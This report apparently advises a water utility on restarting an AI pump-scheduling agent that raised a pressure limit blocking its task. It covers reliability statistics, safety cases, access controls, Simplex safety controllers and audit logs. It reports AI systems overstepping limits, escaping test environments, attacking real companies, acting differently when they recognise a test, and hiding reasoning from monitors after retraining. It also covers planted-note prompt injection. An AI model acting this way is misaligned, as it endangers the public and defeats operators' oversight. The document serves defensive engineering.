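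The ranking of the evidence depends somewhat on the cause. If the label was wrong, correcting it and replaying the incident might be nearly enough. If the agent raised the limit because the limit was blocking its task, there is no single part to replace. Rewording an instruction or retraining the model may not remove the agent's tendency to do this, so the varied tests matter most.

Replay can mean testing the new controls or testing the agent. To test the controls, engineers can send the agent's recorded commands to a test copy of the pump controller and see whether the controls reject them. The result should be the same every time. To test the agent, they can put it back in the same situation and let it act again. One such run proves little, because the agent may act differently the next time.

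The engineers should also vary the recorded commands, because a control that blocks one large change to the limit might allow ten small ones, or the same change made through a different tool. Replay can expose weak controls as well as confirm good ones. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the incident that prompted it.

Independent review comes last because it mainly checks the other evidence, but it is still worth paying for. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in while collecting transcripts for outside evaluators, after its own search had missed it. The reviewer needs the raw records, since a review of the supplier's summary can only confirm that it is consistent. In the National Law Review, Epstein Becker Green advise organisations to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that legal privilege protects the findings. That may be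 prudent, but a report that the control-room staff can't read won't help them decide when to rely on the agent.

### What the October 2026 guidance asks for before a restart

One of the ten practices in the guidance covers recovery. The table lists its recommendations, as the National Law Review summarises them, beside what each might mean at the utility.

| Recommendation | At the utility |
|---|---|
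| Rebuild from verified baselines of the model weights, the software around the model and the tool configurations | Reinstall the agent from checked copies, and have the supplier confirm the model version |
| Patch or report any weakness the agent exploited | Remove the account's permission to change the pressure limit |
| Check that monitors, logs, lists of permitted network addresses, shutdown and permission restrictions all work | Trigger each one on purpose |
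| Verify that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replay | Send the recorded limit change to a test controller and confirm that it raises an alarm |
| Document the decision and the residual risk, and write an after-action report | Have a named manager sign a list of what could still go wrong |
| Use "training-safe recovery" after incidents in training | Ask the supplier how it retrained the model and how it looked for concealment |

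The first row includes the word "verified" because a copy of the system from the day before the override may already contain the mislabelled field or an attacker's planted note. Someone has to compare the copy with what the engineers intended, however old it is.

Residual risk is the danger that remains after the repairs. An entry about it needs more detail than "some residual risk remains" to be useful to the next shift. For example, it could record that the agent might still empty the tank during a heatwave, that level switches should prevent this, that nobody has tested them above a certain level of demand, and that the operations director accepts the risk until June.

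Training-safe recovery means retraining that neither reinforces the behaviour behind an incident nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. Retraining can make misbehaviour harder to detect if, for example, the supplier penalises the model whenever its written reasoning mentions getting around a limit. The model could reduce the penalties by respecting limits, or by leaving that part out of its reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning would report success in both cases. The supplier should therefore judge the retrained model by what it does to the simulated controller, in tests not used in the retraining. The recommendation covers incidents during training, but it also matters to the utility if the supplier trains on the transcript of the override.

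According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies say operators should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. On its own, this is a weak test, because a director can be satisfied for poor reasons, such as cost. The agencies also recommend external auditors and evaluators, who can at least ask what the director's satisfaction is based on.

### How much clean operation is enough?

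Suppose the agent goes back to work and makes n schedule changes, all authorized. If each change has the same independent chance p of being unauthorized, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is about 3/n.

The agent must make about 2,995 changes, none of them unauthorized, to show with 95% confidence that its rate of unauthorized changes is below 1 in 1,000. At 40 changes a day, that takes 75 days. If one change during the trial is unauthorized, the total rises to about 4,740 changes, or 119 days. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 changes with none unauthorized, or about 20 years.

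At 40 changes a day, a target of one override in 1,000 changes allows one every 25 days. The old agent would have met that target without any repair. Its record of one override in a year's 14,600 changes puts an upper bound of about 1 in 3,100 on its override rate. If it raises the limit once a year on average, it has an 81% chance of completing a 75-day trial without doing so, even with the fault still present. A clean trial of that length is therefore almost no evidence that the fault has been fixed.

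Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem in terms of what happens next. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program's failure rate and sees it run for a time t without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time T without failing is

t / (t + T)

A system that has run without failure for some period has an even chance of doing so for the same period again. So after 75 clean days, the utility would have a 50% chance of another 75 clean days and a 17% chance (75/440) of a clean year. Better mathematics can't make up for the missing evidence. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of a requirement for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, which nobody could confirm by watching aircraft fly.

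### Starting again after another failure

Littlewood's later paper with David Wright, *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997), deals with software that has failed its trial. Its example is a program that had to shut down a nuclear reactor when sensors showed trouble, and was meant to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. About 4,600 simulated demands without a failure would have shown this with 99% confidence. If the program failed on one of them, engineers would have to remove the fault and decide how long the next test should be.

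One proposal was to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the same test. Littlewood and Wright object that this ignores the failure in the first test. An owner who can retry without limit will eventually pass, even if nobody has improved the program. Suppose the test is meant to show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in 1,000 demands. A program that fails exactly once in 1,000 demands will pass one time in 20, so it has a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The utility should ask its supplier for the number of test runs as well as the report on the successful one.

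The first alternative counts every demand since testing began. With one failure, 99% confidence requires about 6,635 demands in total. A program that failed on its 1,000th demand would therefore have to complete another 5,635 without failing, which is more than the original test required. Under the utility's less demanding 95% standard, an agent that raised the limit again on day 50 would need another 69 days without a failure.

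This rule is lenient when the failure comes late, which is how the unrepaired agent could pass after a year of good schedules. Littlewood and Wright prefer to set the target as a prediction about a stated future period. For a system that runs continuously, with j failures in a time t, the chance of no failures in the next period T is

(t / (t + T))^(j + 1)

After one year without an override, the chance that the next year will also be clean is one half, compared with one quarter if there was one override. To reach a 90% chance of a clean year, the utility would need nine years without an override, or about 18 and a half years with only one. Under this rule, a failure always makes the next test longer, however late the failure occurs.

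Littlewood and Wright do not count removing the fault as evidence that the system has become more reliable. Removing a fault may hardly change the failure rate, because some faults cause errors far more often than others. In data on several large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which Littlewood and Wright admit their model leaves out. This omission is probably more serious for an AI agent, because retraining can change how it handles every task, not just the one that went wrong.

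### Counting opportunities instead of actions

All these calculations treat the agent's schedule changes as independent trials, but forty changes on one mild day largely repeat the same test. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work showing that even small departures from independence can significantly change the result.

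Suppose, as before, that the agent raises the limit only in conditions that arise about one night a month. A 75-day trial will include two or three such nights, so the utility has at most three relevant observations, not 2,995. Even if the agent leaves the limit alone on all three, it could still be an agent that would raise it on 63% of such nights. To show that the rate is below 10%, the utility would need 29 such nights without the agent raising the limit, which would take more than two years.

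A simulator can produce 29 such nights in an afternoon, which is the main reason to rank varied tests above clean operation. The utility could copy the method of the reactor's testers, who first chose a type of emergency, such as a pipe break, and then varied its details, such as the size and position of the break. The utility could choose a heatwave, a failed pump, a fire or a sudden rise in electricity prices, then vary the tank level and demand in each.

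Some tests should make the task impossible to complete within the limit, a situation in which AISI thinks misbehaviour is more likely. An agent passes if it stops and reports that it cannot fill the tank. The failure rate in these tests won't match the rate in real use, because the testers have deliberately made hard cases common. To estimate the rate in real use, the engineers have to weight each case by how often it occurs there.

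Pooling records is another way to get more evidence. Ten waterworks using the same agent could collect 300,000 clean changes in about two years instead of 20. The total would be weaker evidence than it appears, because Littlewood and Strigini note that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than another. If nine of the ten never gave the agent permission to change a pressure limit, their records don't show what it would do with that permission.

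### An update changes what the utility tested

A clean record is evidence only about the model version that produced it. If the supplier replaces the model once a month, no version will make more than about 1,200 changes, and even a month without failures would support an upper bound of only 1 in 400 on the failure rate. No version would be in use long enough to complete the 75-day trial.

The supplier may reply that its earlier updates have all gone well. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior knowledge of the method should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight good updates, that is 9 in 10. Even this figure assumes that the ninth update resembles the others, and they found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A change the supplier calls minor could still alter how the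 agent treats a limit.

The utility should ask for a fixed version and for notice of any change to it. It can't refuse updates forever, because an old version may have a security weakness that attackers know about. As a compromise, it can rerun the simulated tests on every new version before letting it control a pump, and restart the count of clean changes. A new pump, a rewritten instruction or a new housing estate can also put the agent in a situation that the old record doesn't cover.

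### When the agent recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, the results are not reliable evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

In the 2026 incidents at Anthropic, two of its models stopped attacking once they were convinced that their surroundings were real. A test that looked artificial would therefore have overstated the danger from those models. A utility has more to fear from the opposite case, in which an agent respects the pressure limit because it suspects that someone is checking. The incidents don't establish that a pump-scheduling agent would do this, but they do show that testers cannot assume a model will act the same way whatever it believes about its surroundings.

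Nobody at the utility knows what share of the tests the agent recognises. If that share is q and the agent always behaves well in the tests it recognises, n clean tests support a bound of about 3/(n × (1 − q)) instead of 3/n. If it recognises nine tests in ten, 2,995 clean results count as only about 300, and the bound is 1 in 100. If it recognises all of them, the results provide no evidence about its behaviour at work.

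Testers can make it harder for the agent to recognise a test by building cases from real days, with the gaps and faulty readings that real sensors produce. They can also run the same problem twice, once in an obviously artificial form and once in a realistic one. If the agent never raises the limit in 300 artificial cases but does so in six of 300 realistic ones, the artificial results give no reassurance.

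Running the agent in shadow mode, on live data but with no control over the pumps, also helps, but only partly. The tank level won't respond to the agent's schedules, so an agent that compares the two could work out that nobody is following the schedules. Asking the agent whether it thought it was being tested doesn't solve this, because its answer is only another self-report.

### Using what engineers already know

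The predictions so far are for an observer who knows only the agent's record. The utility's engineers know more. Researchers including Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini developed conservative Bayesian inference, a method for using such knowledge without overstating it.

Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires engineers to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before the trial starts, which few could honestly do. In the conservative version, they state only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses this form of belief as an example. The method then finds the least favourable result across all the full sets of probabilities that fit this statement. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Strigini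 and Povyakalo used it in 2013 to find the smallest probability that a system's next m runs will succeed after n runs without a failure. Salako and Muhammad give a general solution that also covers records containing failures.

Suppose the utility's engineers believe, with some stated confidence, that the repaired agent's rate of unauthorized changes is below 1 in 100,000. Salako and Muhammad's formula then gives these worst-case chances that the following year will be clean:

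| Confidence before the trial | No trial | After 75 clean days | After a clean year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| 50% | 43% | 57% | 72% |

An observer with no prior knowledge would have put the chance at 17% after 75 days and 50% after a year. Most of the confidence in the top row was there before the trial began, and the clean days added little. The utility should therefore spend most of its effort on the evidence behind the 90%.

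The agent's old record cannot support the engineers' 90% confidence, because it contains one override in 14,600 changes. They would need a reason to think the repaired system is different, such as proof that the controller now rejects any attempt by the agent to change the limit. If their 90% is only a feeling, the calculation turns that feeling into a number that looks like evidence. Salako and Muhammad add that the method is conservative only relative to the question asked, the statistical model and the starting beliefs. Starting beliefs that give the most cautious answer to one question may not do so for another.

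### Asking less of the agent

Littlewood and Strigini proposed designing the surrounding system so that it does not need extremely reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidance under which assessors could never assume that safety software, however good it seemed, fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. The reactor program that Littlewood and Wright discuss had a less strict target of one failure in 1,000 demands because the plant had other defences, including a simple backup system that used no software.

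The utility can do something similar with a mechanical relief valve. If the agent goes 75 days without trying to exceed the pressure limit, the utility can be 95% confident that it tries less than once every 25 days, or about 15 times a year. If the valve fails to open once in 1,000 times, dangerous pressure should occur less than once in about 68 years. Without the valve, the agent would need centuries of operation with no attempts to demonstrate the same rate. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent. They would not be if the agent could change the valve's setting, or if the same neglected maintenance had misled the agent and left the valve stuck.

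The valve makes the agent less dangerous but not more trustworthy, and it protects against only one kind of harm. For example, it cannot stop the agent from emptying the tank before a fire.

### Safety cases

At some point the utility has to weigh the cause, the tests, the clean days and the valve together and make one decision. Littlewood and Wright observe in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence for the Quantitative Assessment* that assessors often do this informally. The utility can instead write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain requires safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

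The argument starts with a claim narrow enough to be false. "The agent is safe" is too vague. The utility might instead claim that from October to April the agent can schedule four named pumps, within the present pressure limit, without causing a burst main or an empty tank more than once in 50 years. That depends on several smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

- The agent cannot change the limit. Engineers sent the controller the recorded override and many variants of it, and it rejected them all.
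- A bad schedule within the limit does little harm. Level switches took over in time during drills with a low tank and a morning peak.
- Staff can stop the agent and run the pumps without it. The night shift did so, with its usual numbers, on a stated date.
- The version in service is the one the engineers tested. The supplier has fixed it and will announce any change.

Setting out the argument this way shows that it requires much less than perfect obedience from the agent itself. It also shows when the argument stops applying. A new model version would undermine the last claim, and a hot May would fall outside the dates it covers.

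The usual objection to safety cases is that people write them to get approval, so they look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an independent review later found that the document had missed the main dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A utility that has watched its agent produce thousands of good schedules could easily make the same assumption.

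One remedy is to have someone outside the project look for flaws in the argument, with access to the raw records and the authority to delay the restart. Their objections should stay in the document next to the replies, so that readers can judge the replies. Adding more evidence of the same kind helps less than it seems to, because two test reports from the same supplier, based on the same simulator, may share the simulator's errors. Littlewood and Strigini found that a good development record combined with a long failure-free trial gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

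If the utility can't justify giving the agent its old job back, it may be able to justify a smaller one, such as proposing schedules that a person checks and enters. It may also decide that using level switches instead is worth a slightly higher electricity bill.

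## How can access controls reduce what depends on trust?

Access controls determine what an account can read, change and connect to. With them, the water utility can enforce some of its instructions without relying on the agent to follow them. The first claim in the utility's safety case was that the agent cannot change the pressure limit. If the pump controller rejects every attempt, that claim holds even if the agent decides to change the limit, an attacker plants text in the maintenance notes, or the supplier installs a different model version.

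### Limits outside the model

On the night of the override, the agent had been told not to raise the pressure limit, but its account had permission to do so. A model processes its instructions together with everything else it reads, so a planted note or a badly worded goal can outweigh them. A check in the pump controller needs only a few lines of ordinary code to compare the requested pressure with a stored number. It gives the same result for the same inputs, and maintenance notes are not among those inputs.

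Engineers can also test the check far more thoroughly than they can test the agent. If the limit is 6.0 bar, they can send the controller 201 requests, covering 0 to 20 bar in steps of 0.1, and confirm that it rejects every request above 6.0. It could take decades of operation without a request above 6.0 bar to show that the agent almost never makes one.

NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on agent security in March 2026. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that several of them, including those from the security companies Elastic and CrowdStrike, call for at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. Some of these companies sell such protection. Other comments cite attacks that adapted to a model's defences and got past them more than 90% of the time, though that figure describes determined attackers, not routine operation at a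 waterworks. The utility can accept the recommendation without relying on the figure, since one ignored instruction was enough to raise the limit.

Even with enforcement, the utility must trust the controller, the number stored in it and the people who can change that number, but these are all easier to check than a language model.

### The procurement agent

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In one of its invented scenarios, an agent approves purchases and corresponds with suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually begin to rely on its decisions.

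An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. Through the tool, the attacker can do everything the agent can, including altering contracts and approving payments. No alarm goes off, because the records show a trusted agent doing its usual work. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

The same thing could happen at the utility. Someone who can write maintenance notes may have no access to the pumps, but the agent that reads the notes does. This risk depends on what the agent's account can do and who can influence the agent, not on the quality of its past schedules.

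### Identity, privileges and credentials

Each agent needs its own account and cryptographic keys. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) warns that when agents use human credentials, an organisation can no longer prove who did what. If an agent logs in as a human supervisor, the organisation also can't cut off the agent's access without locking the supervisor out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of agents, refusing any key that is not on it, and regularly checking the register against the agents actually running.

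Least privilege then limits what the account can do. Suppose the control system has 600 settings and the agent needs to change only eight of them, the on/off switch and the speed of each of four pumps. The utility should remove the agent's permission to change the other 592. The agent also needs to read tank levels, the demand forecast and electricity prices, but not to change them. It should have no permission to widen its own access or pass it on to another agent.

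Dividing the work between agents can limit what an injected instruction achieves. One agent, with no access to the pumps, could read the maintenance notes and pass on only fixed fields, such as "pump 3, unavailable until Friday", to the agent that sets the schedule, which would never see the notes. A planted note could still take a pump out of the schedule, but it could not get an instruction to raise the limit through to that agent.

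Short-lived credentials reduce the value of a stolen key. If the agent receives a new key for each schedule change and the key expires after five minutes, a thief has five minutes to use it, whereas a stolen permanent password works until somebody notices the theft. Short-lived keys don't help if the attacker controls the agent, because the agent can request another key.

For that reason, the system should check permission before every action. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps using authorisation decisions stored at start-up after an attacker compromises one of its components. A check on each request would establish which agent is calling, which setting it is trying to change, to what value, and whether that is allowed now. If the supervisor withdraws permission at 6:00, a request at 6:01 fails. Where the agent acts on a person's behalf, the check should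 also cover that person's permissions. Otherwise, staff could use the agent to do things they cannot do themselves.

A list of allowed destinations limits where the agent can connect. The pump agent needs to reach only the forecast service, the price feed and the pump controller, so the network can block everything else. Such a list would have kept Anthropic's models away from the real companies they attacked. But the list has to be kept up to date. If the forecast service changes its address, the agent will stop working, and someone in a hurry may fix the problem by letting the agent connect to the whole internet.

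Finally, some actions need a person's approval because nobody can undo them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples. They say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. The utility might require approval for flushing a main or draining a tank, but not for a small change in pump speed. The approval screen should show the command as the controller received it. If it shows the agent's summary instead, the supervisor could approve something different from what the pumps will do.

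These controls mostly extend ordinary security practice. Detailed standards for agents are still missing, and in May 2026 NIST's volume of controls for agentic AI was still only planned.

### Sending data out of the control network

Many AI systems in a plant need its data but don't need to connect to its equipment. CISA and its partners recommend that the control network push data out, rather than give the AI system standing access to the network. Where data has to reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer. The strictest form uses a device with only a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other, so no software fault can reverse the flow.

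This suits a system that predicts when a pump will need maintenance. The scheduling agent is harder to accommodate because its schedule has to reach the pumps. A person could read the schedule and enter it by hand. Alternatively, the agent could leave a file outside the control network, with a pump number, a start time and a speed on each line. A small program inside the network would collect the file, discard any line that broke the format or the limits, and pass on the rest, so the agent would never open a connection to the plant.

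The file is safer than a login, but the utility could no longer claim that nothing from outside can affect its pumps, because the file could. The agencies also advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, which favours having staff enter the schedule by hand wherever they have time to check it properly.

### Hard limits on setpoints

A setpoint is the value a controller tries to maintain, such as 5.0 bar at the pump outlet. The simplest way to bound it is clamping:

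setpoint used = max(lowest allowed, min(highest allowed, setpoint requested))

If the controller clamps requests to an allowed range of 3.0 to 5.5 bar, a request for 7.0 becomes 5.5 and a request for 4.8 goes through unchanged. Clamping keeps the pumps running when the agent requests too much pressure, but if it happens silently, operators may not notice the excessive request. The controller should therefore raise an alarm whenever it changes a request.

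Clamping the setpoint doesn't guarantee that the pressure stays within the limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that are within a limit now from states that can stay within it. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit the wall yet, but it can't stop in time. Similarly, the pressure in a main can be below 6.0 bar but rising too fast for the pumps to slow down safely. The utility needs a safeguard that acts before the pressure reaches the limit.

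### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described one solution, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". According to Crenshaw (2008), it switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, so that the system gains the features of the first while keeping the safety of the second. Separate decision logic determines which controller is in charge.

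*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort lists. Engineers have proved the slower one correct, but the faster one is too complicated to prove. The system runs the fast program and checks that its output is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the output is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program instead, so the result is always correct even if the fast program is full of errors.

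Commands to a physical process are harder to check because nobody may be able to tell whether they are correct. Sha proposes checking only whether the system could still recover after carrying out a command. The decision logic rejects commands that might lead to instability and allows the rest without confirming that they are correct. The Boeing 777 works similarly. Its sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range its backup can handle. The backup uses control rules from the Boeing 747, which by 2008 had been in use for more than 25 years.

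For the 6.0 bar pressure limit, the utility's engineers first have to decide when the simple controller should take over. Waiting until the pressure reaches 6.0 bar is too late. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines "recoverable" states as those from which the simple controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. Engineers commonly make the switch slightly before the system leaves these states, with a margin for how much it can change between checks.

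Suppose the simple controller, after taking over, has to slow the pumps gradually to avoid water hammer, and the pressure may rise by another 0.3 bar before it falls. The recoverable region then ends at 5.7 bar. If the pressure can rise by at most 0.05 bar a second and the decision logic checks it every two seconds, it can rise by 0.1 bar between checks, so the switch has to happen at 5.6 bar. Checking every ten seconds would lower that to 5.2 bar and leave the agent much less room to work.

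The night of the override might then go as follows:

1. The agent asks to raise the limit to 7.0 bar. The limit is stored in the decision logic, where the agent's account can't write, so the request fails and the supervisor gets an alarm.
2. The agent asks to start another pump. The decision logic calculates that the pressure would reach 5.9 bar and rejects the request. It accepts a different schedule that would reach 5.4 bar, although that schedule wastes some electricity.
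3. At three in the morning the town uses less water than forecast, and the pressure climbs to 5.6 bar. The simple controller takes over and slows the pumps. The pressure peaks below 6.0 bar and settles at 5.0.
4. The agent does not regain control as soon as the pressure falls to 5.59 bar, because the two controllers might then alternate every few seconds. The utility could require ten minutes below 5.3 bar, plus the supervisor's approval if the agent had made a forbidden request.

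The simple controller must also stop the tank from emptying. The level switches from the fallback mode can do that, but they respond only to the water level, so engineers would have to add a rule for pressure. Even then, keeping water in the tank during a large fire might require pumping above the pressure limit, so the engineers need to decide beforehand which risk to take.

### What the guarantee depends on

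If properly built, an arrangement like this protects the process whatever the main controller does. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the arrangement again every time the main controller changes. This helps the utility considerably, because its record of clean operation starts again with every model update. After an update, it could still rely on its evidence that pressure stays below 6.0 bar, but it would need new evidence that the agent makes good schedules. Hobbs and colleagues add that such protection does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

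The main controller can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A system that monitored the aircraft for an imminent collision with the ground, whatever the cause, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

However, the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision logic run correctly, because the original Simplex design protects the plant only against faults in the complex controller (*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, 2017). Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part acts in time, and that it works despite the expected faults. Under these requirements, the utility could not run the decision logic and the agent on one computer with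 a shared administrator password.

The calculation must also match the real pipes, allowing for sticking valves and inaccurate gauges. If a gauge reads 0.4 bar too low, the switch at 5.6 bar will happen when the true pressure is already 6.0. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's article, notes that chemical plants often lack a precise mathematical model, so engineers may have to find the recoverable region by experiment. They may have to do the same for a water network with old, partly mapped pipes.

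Engineers may also be unable to prove the backup controller safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. This allows more capable backup controllers, including neural networks, but the utility then depends more on the checks. For four pumps, a backup that engineers can fully understand is probably better.

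### A separate safety shutdown

The decision logic can fail too, so hazardous plants usually have a safety system that shares as little as possible with the equipment that runs the process. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* gives the example of Canadian nuclear regulation, which requires a power station's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems. Separation is partly meant to keep the safety system simple enough to verify.

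The utility's mechanical relief valve already works this way, since it has no network connection and needs no electricity. An automatic pump shutdown would need its own pressure gauge and wiring, and nobody should be able to adjust it from the network that carries the agent's commands. A sudden shutdown can crack a pipe, so it should be the last defence to act. For example, the simple controller might take over at 5.6 bar, the relief valve might open at 6.2 bar, and the shutdown might stop the pumps at 6.5 bar.

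### What these limits cost and what they miss

An agent can do harm through a series of actions that are each permitted. Starting a pump once is harmless, but starting it 20 times in an hour can overheat its motor and send repeated pressure waves through old pipe. The utility can require 15 minutes between starts, but it cannot list every harmful combination in advance. Limits on results, such as a minimum tank level, catch some combinations that nobody thought of. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend fail-safe settings that make an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.

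A limit can also be wrong. If an engineer enters 87, which is 6.0 bar in pounds per square inch, into a field that expects bar, the limit will never take effect. Or a limit of 6.0 bar may have been right when the pipe was new but is now too high. The controller will enforce either number. A second person should check every change to a limit, and someone should then send a test request that the controller should reject and confirm that it does.

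Capable agents may find mistakes that people have overlooked in the controls, as OpenAI's agents did when they got out of their test environment. A second layer of protection helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first, as with the relief valve. If both layers take their rules from the same configuration file, one error in the file can disable both. The agencies recommend regularly assessing whether an agent can get past its safeguards. The utility should do this in a test system, and investigate requests that the controls reject in live operation.

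Tight limits also reduce the benefit. Suppose the utility wants to pump 3,000 cubic metres during six hours of cheap electricity, which requires 500 an hour, but the lower pressure cuts the flow to 450. It must then pump the last 300 cubic metres in the daytime. If daytime electricity costs twice as much, pumping the full 3,000 will cost about 10% more. Approvals also take staff time.

### Do agents belong in critical systems at all?

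The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give it broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise resilience and reversibility over efficiency. Yet they acknowledge in the same document that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure.

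The December 2025 guidance on operational technology is more permissive. CISA and its partners describe how AI agents can streamline operations in such environments, but say that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions there. They advise operators to consider first whether an established technology would meet the need.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that the problem is how to bound and supervise AI in critical infrastructure, not whether to use it. They propose four forms of oversight:

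| Form of oversight | What people do | Example use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Set constraints and fallbacks beforehand | Balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and take over if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approve an action before it happens | Restoring service after a failure |
| Human in command | Set the goals, limits and rules for escalation | Managing a large-scale crisis |

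Their case for full automation is strongest where people are too slow to act. But they warn that AI copes poorly with situations unlike its training data, so they leave crises to people. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a compromise for vehicles and robots. General-purpose AI models help with perception and planning but do not directly control the machine. A learned controller does that, supervised by a Simplex arrangement.

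Part of the disagreement is that people have different systems in mind. A small trained model that balances a grid and has no other access is very different from an agent that reads notes and chooses its own methods. The agencies' warning is mainly about such agents, while Sharma and Pursiainen discuss AI in infrastructure more broadly, with an emphasis on robots.

The dispute over the pump agent is whether enforced limits can make a high-risk task low-risk. In a comment summarised by Wallsten and Oh Lam, Princeton researchers argue that critical infrastructure needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. With 14,600 schedule changes a year, that means between about 15 bad changes a year and one every seven years. Fifteen a year may be tolerable if a bad change can only waste electricity, but even one every seven years may be too many if it can burst a main. The limits therefore change the risk, but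 only for harms that engineers have anticipated.

The better argument against giving this agent control is that the utility hardly needs it, since level switches can run the pumps. An agent would be more useful in a process that no simple controller can manage. But it would also be hardest to bound there, because Simplex requires a simple controller that can keep the process safe.

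## What must an audit log contain, and when can it be believed?

Limits in the pump controller can stop the agent from raising the pressure, but the water utility still needs to know what else the agent did, and why. An audit log is meant to show this. It is a time-stamped record of what a system received, tried and did, which other people can check. The supervisor's log entry for the override contained only an account name, a setting and a time, which was not enough to establish the cause.

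### What an investigator needs

Published checklists largely agree on the basics. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* lists the agent's identity, the model version, timestamps, inputs, outputs, tool calls, human interventions and whether each action succeeded. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* adds a record of who delegated authority to the agent and a snapshot of its configuration. A plant also needs a record of the physical effect. An entry for the override might look like this:

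| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and task | Entry 184,220; task 7731, "fill tank by 06:00 at lowest cost" |
| Time | 02:17:04 by the plant clock; reached the log server at 02:17:05 |
| Acting identity | Pump-scheduling agent, using its own key |
| Acting for | Operations manager, through a standing instruction |
| Software | Model version 4.2.1; instructions revision 18 |
| Inputs | Tank 41% full; cheap electricity until 06:00; maintenance file, fingerprint 9c1e… |
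| Refused attempts | 02:15 and 02:16, start pump 4; forecast pressure above 6.0 bar |
| Action requested | Raise upper pressure limit from 6.0 to 7.0 bar |
| Permission | Allowed; access rules revision 31 let this account change all 600 settings |
| Approval | None required, none given |
| Result | Controller accepted the change at 02:17:05 |
| Effect | Outlet gauge: 5.4 bar at 02:17, 6.6 bar at 02:40 |

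In this version of the night, the controller twice refused to start a fourth pump, and the agent then raised the limit that had prevented it. If a mislabelled field had been the cause, the requested value would probably have made sense as a pump speed, such as 1,450 revolutions a minute. An investigator would test for a planted note by finding the copy of the maintenance file that matches the fingerprint and checking who last edited it.

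CISA and its partners recommend logging the AI system under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine. The sample record also names the person the agent acts for. If the supervisor asks the agent to prepare for a hydrant test, a log with only her name would make her responsible for every command, and a log with only the agent's name would hide her request. Where several agents share a job, their entries also need a common task number. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, several agents handle a payment together, and the logs are so fragmented that nobody can work out which agent caused an error.

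According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, a separate policy layer should decide whether to allow each action and record the decision with the version of the rules it applied. In the sample, the "permission" field shows that the utility had mistakenly let the agent's account change everything.

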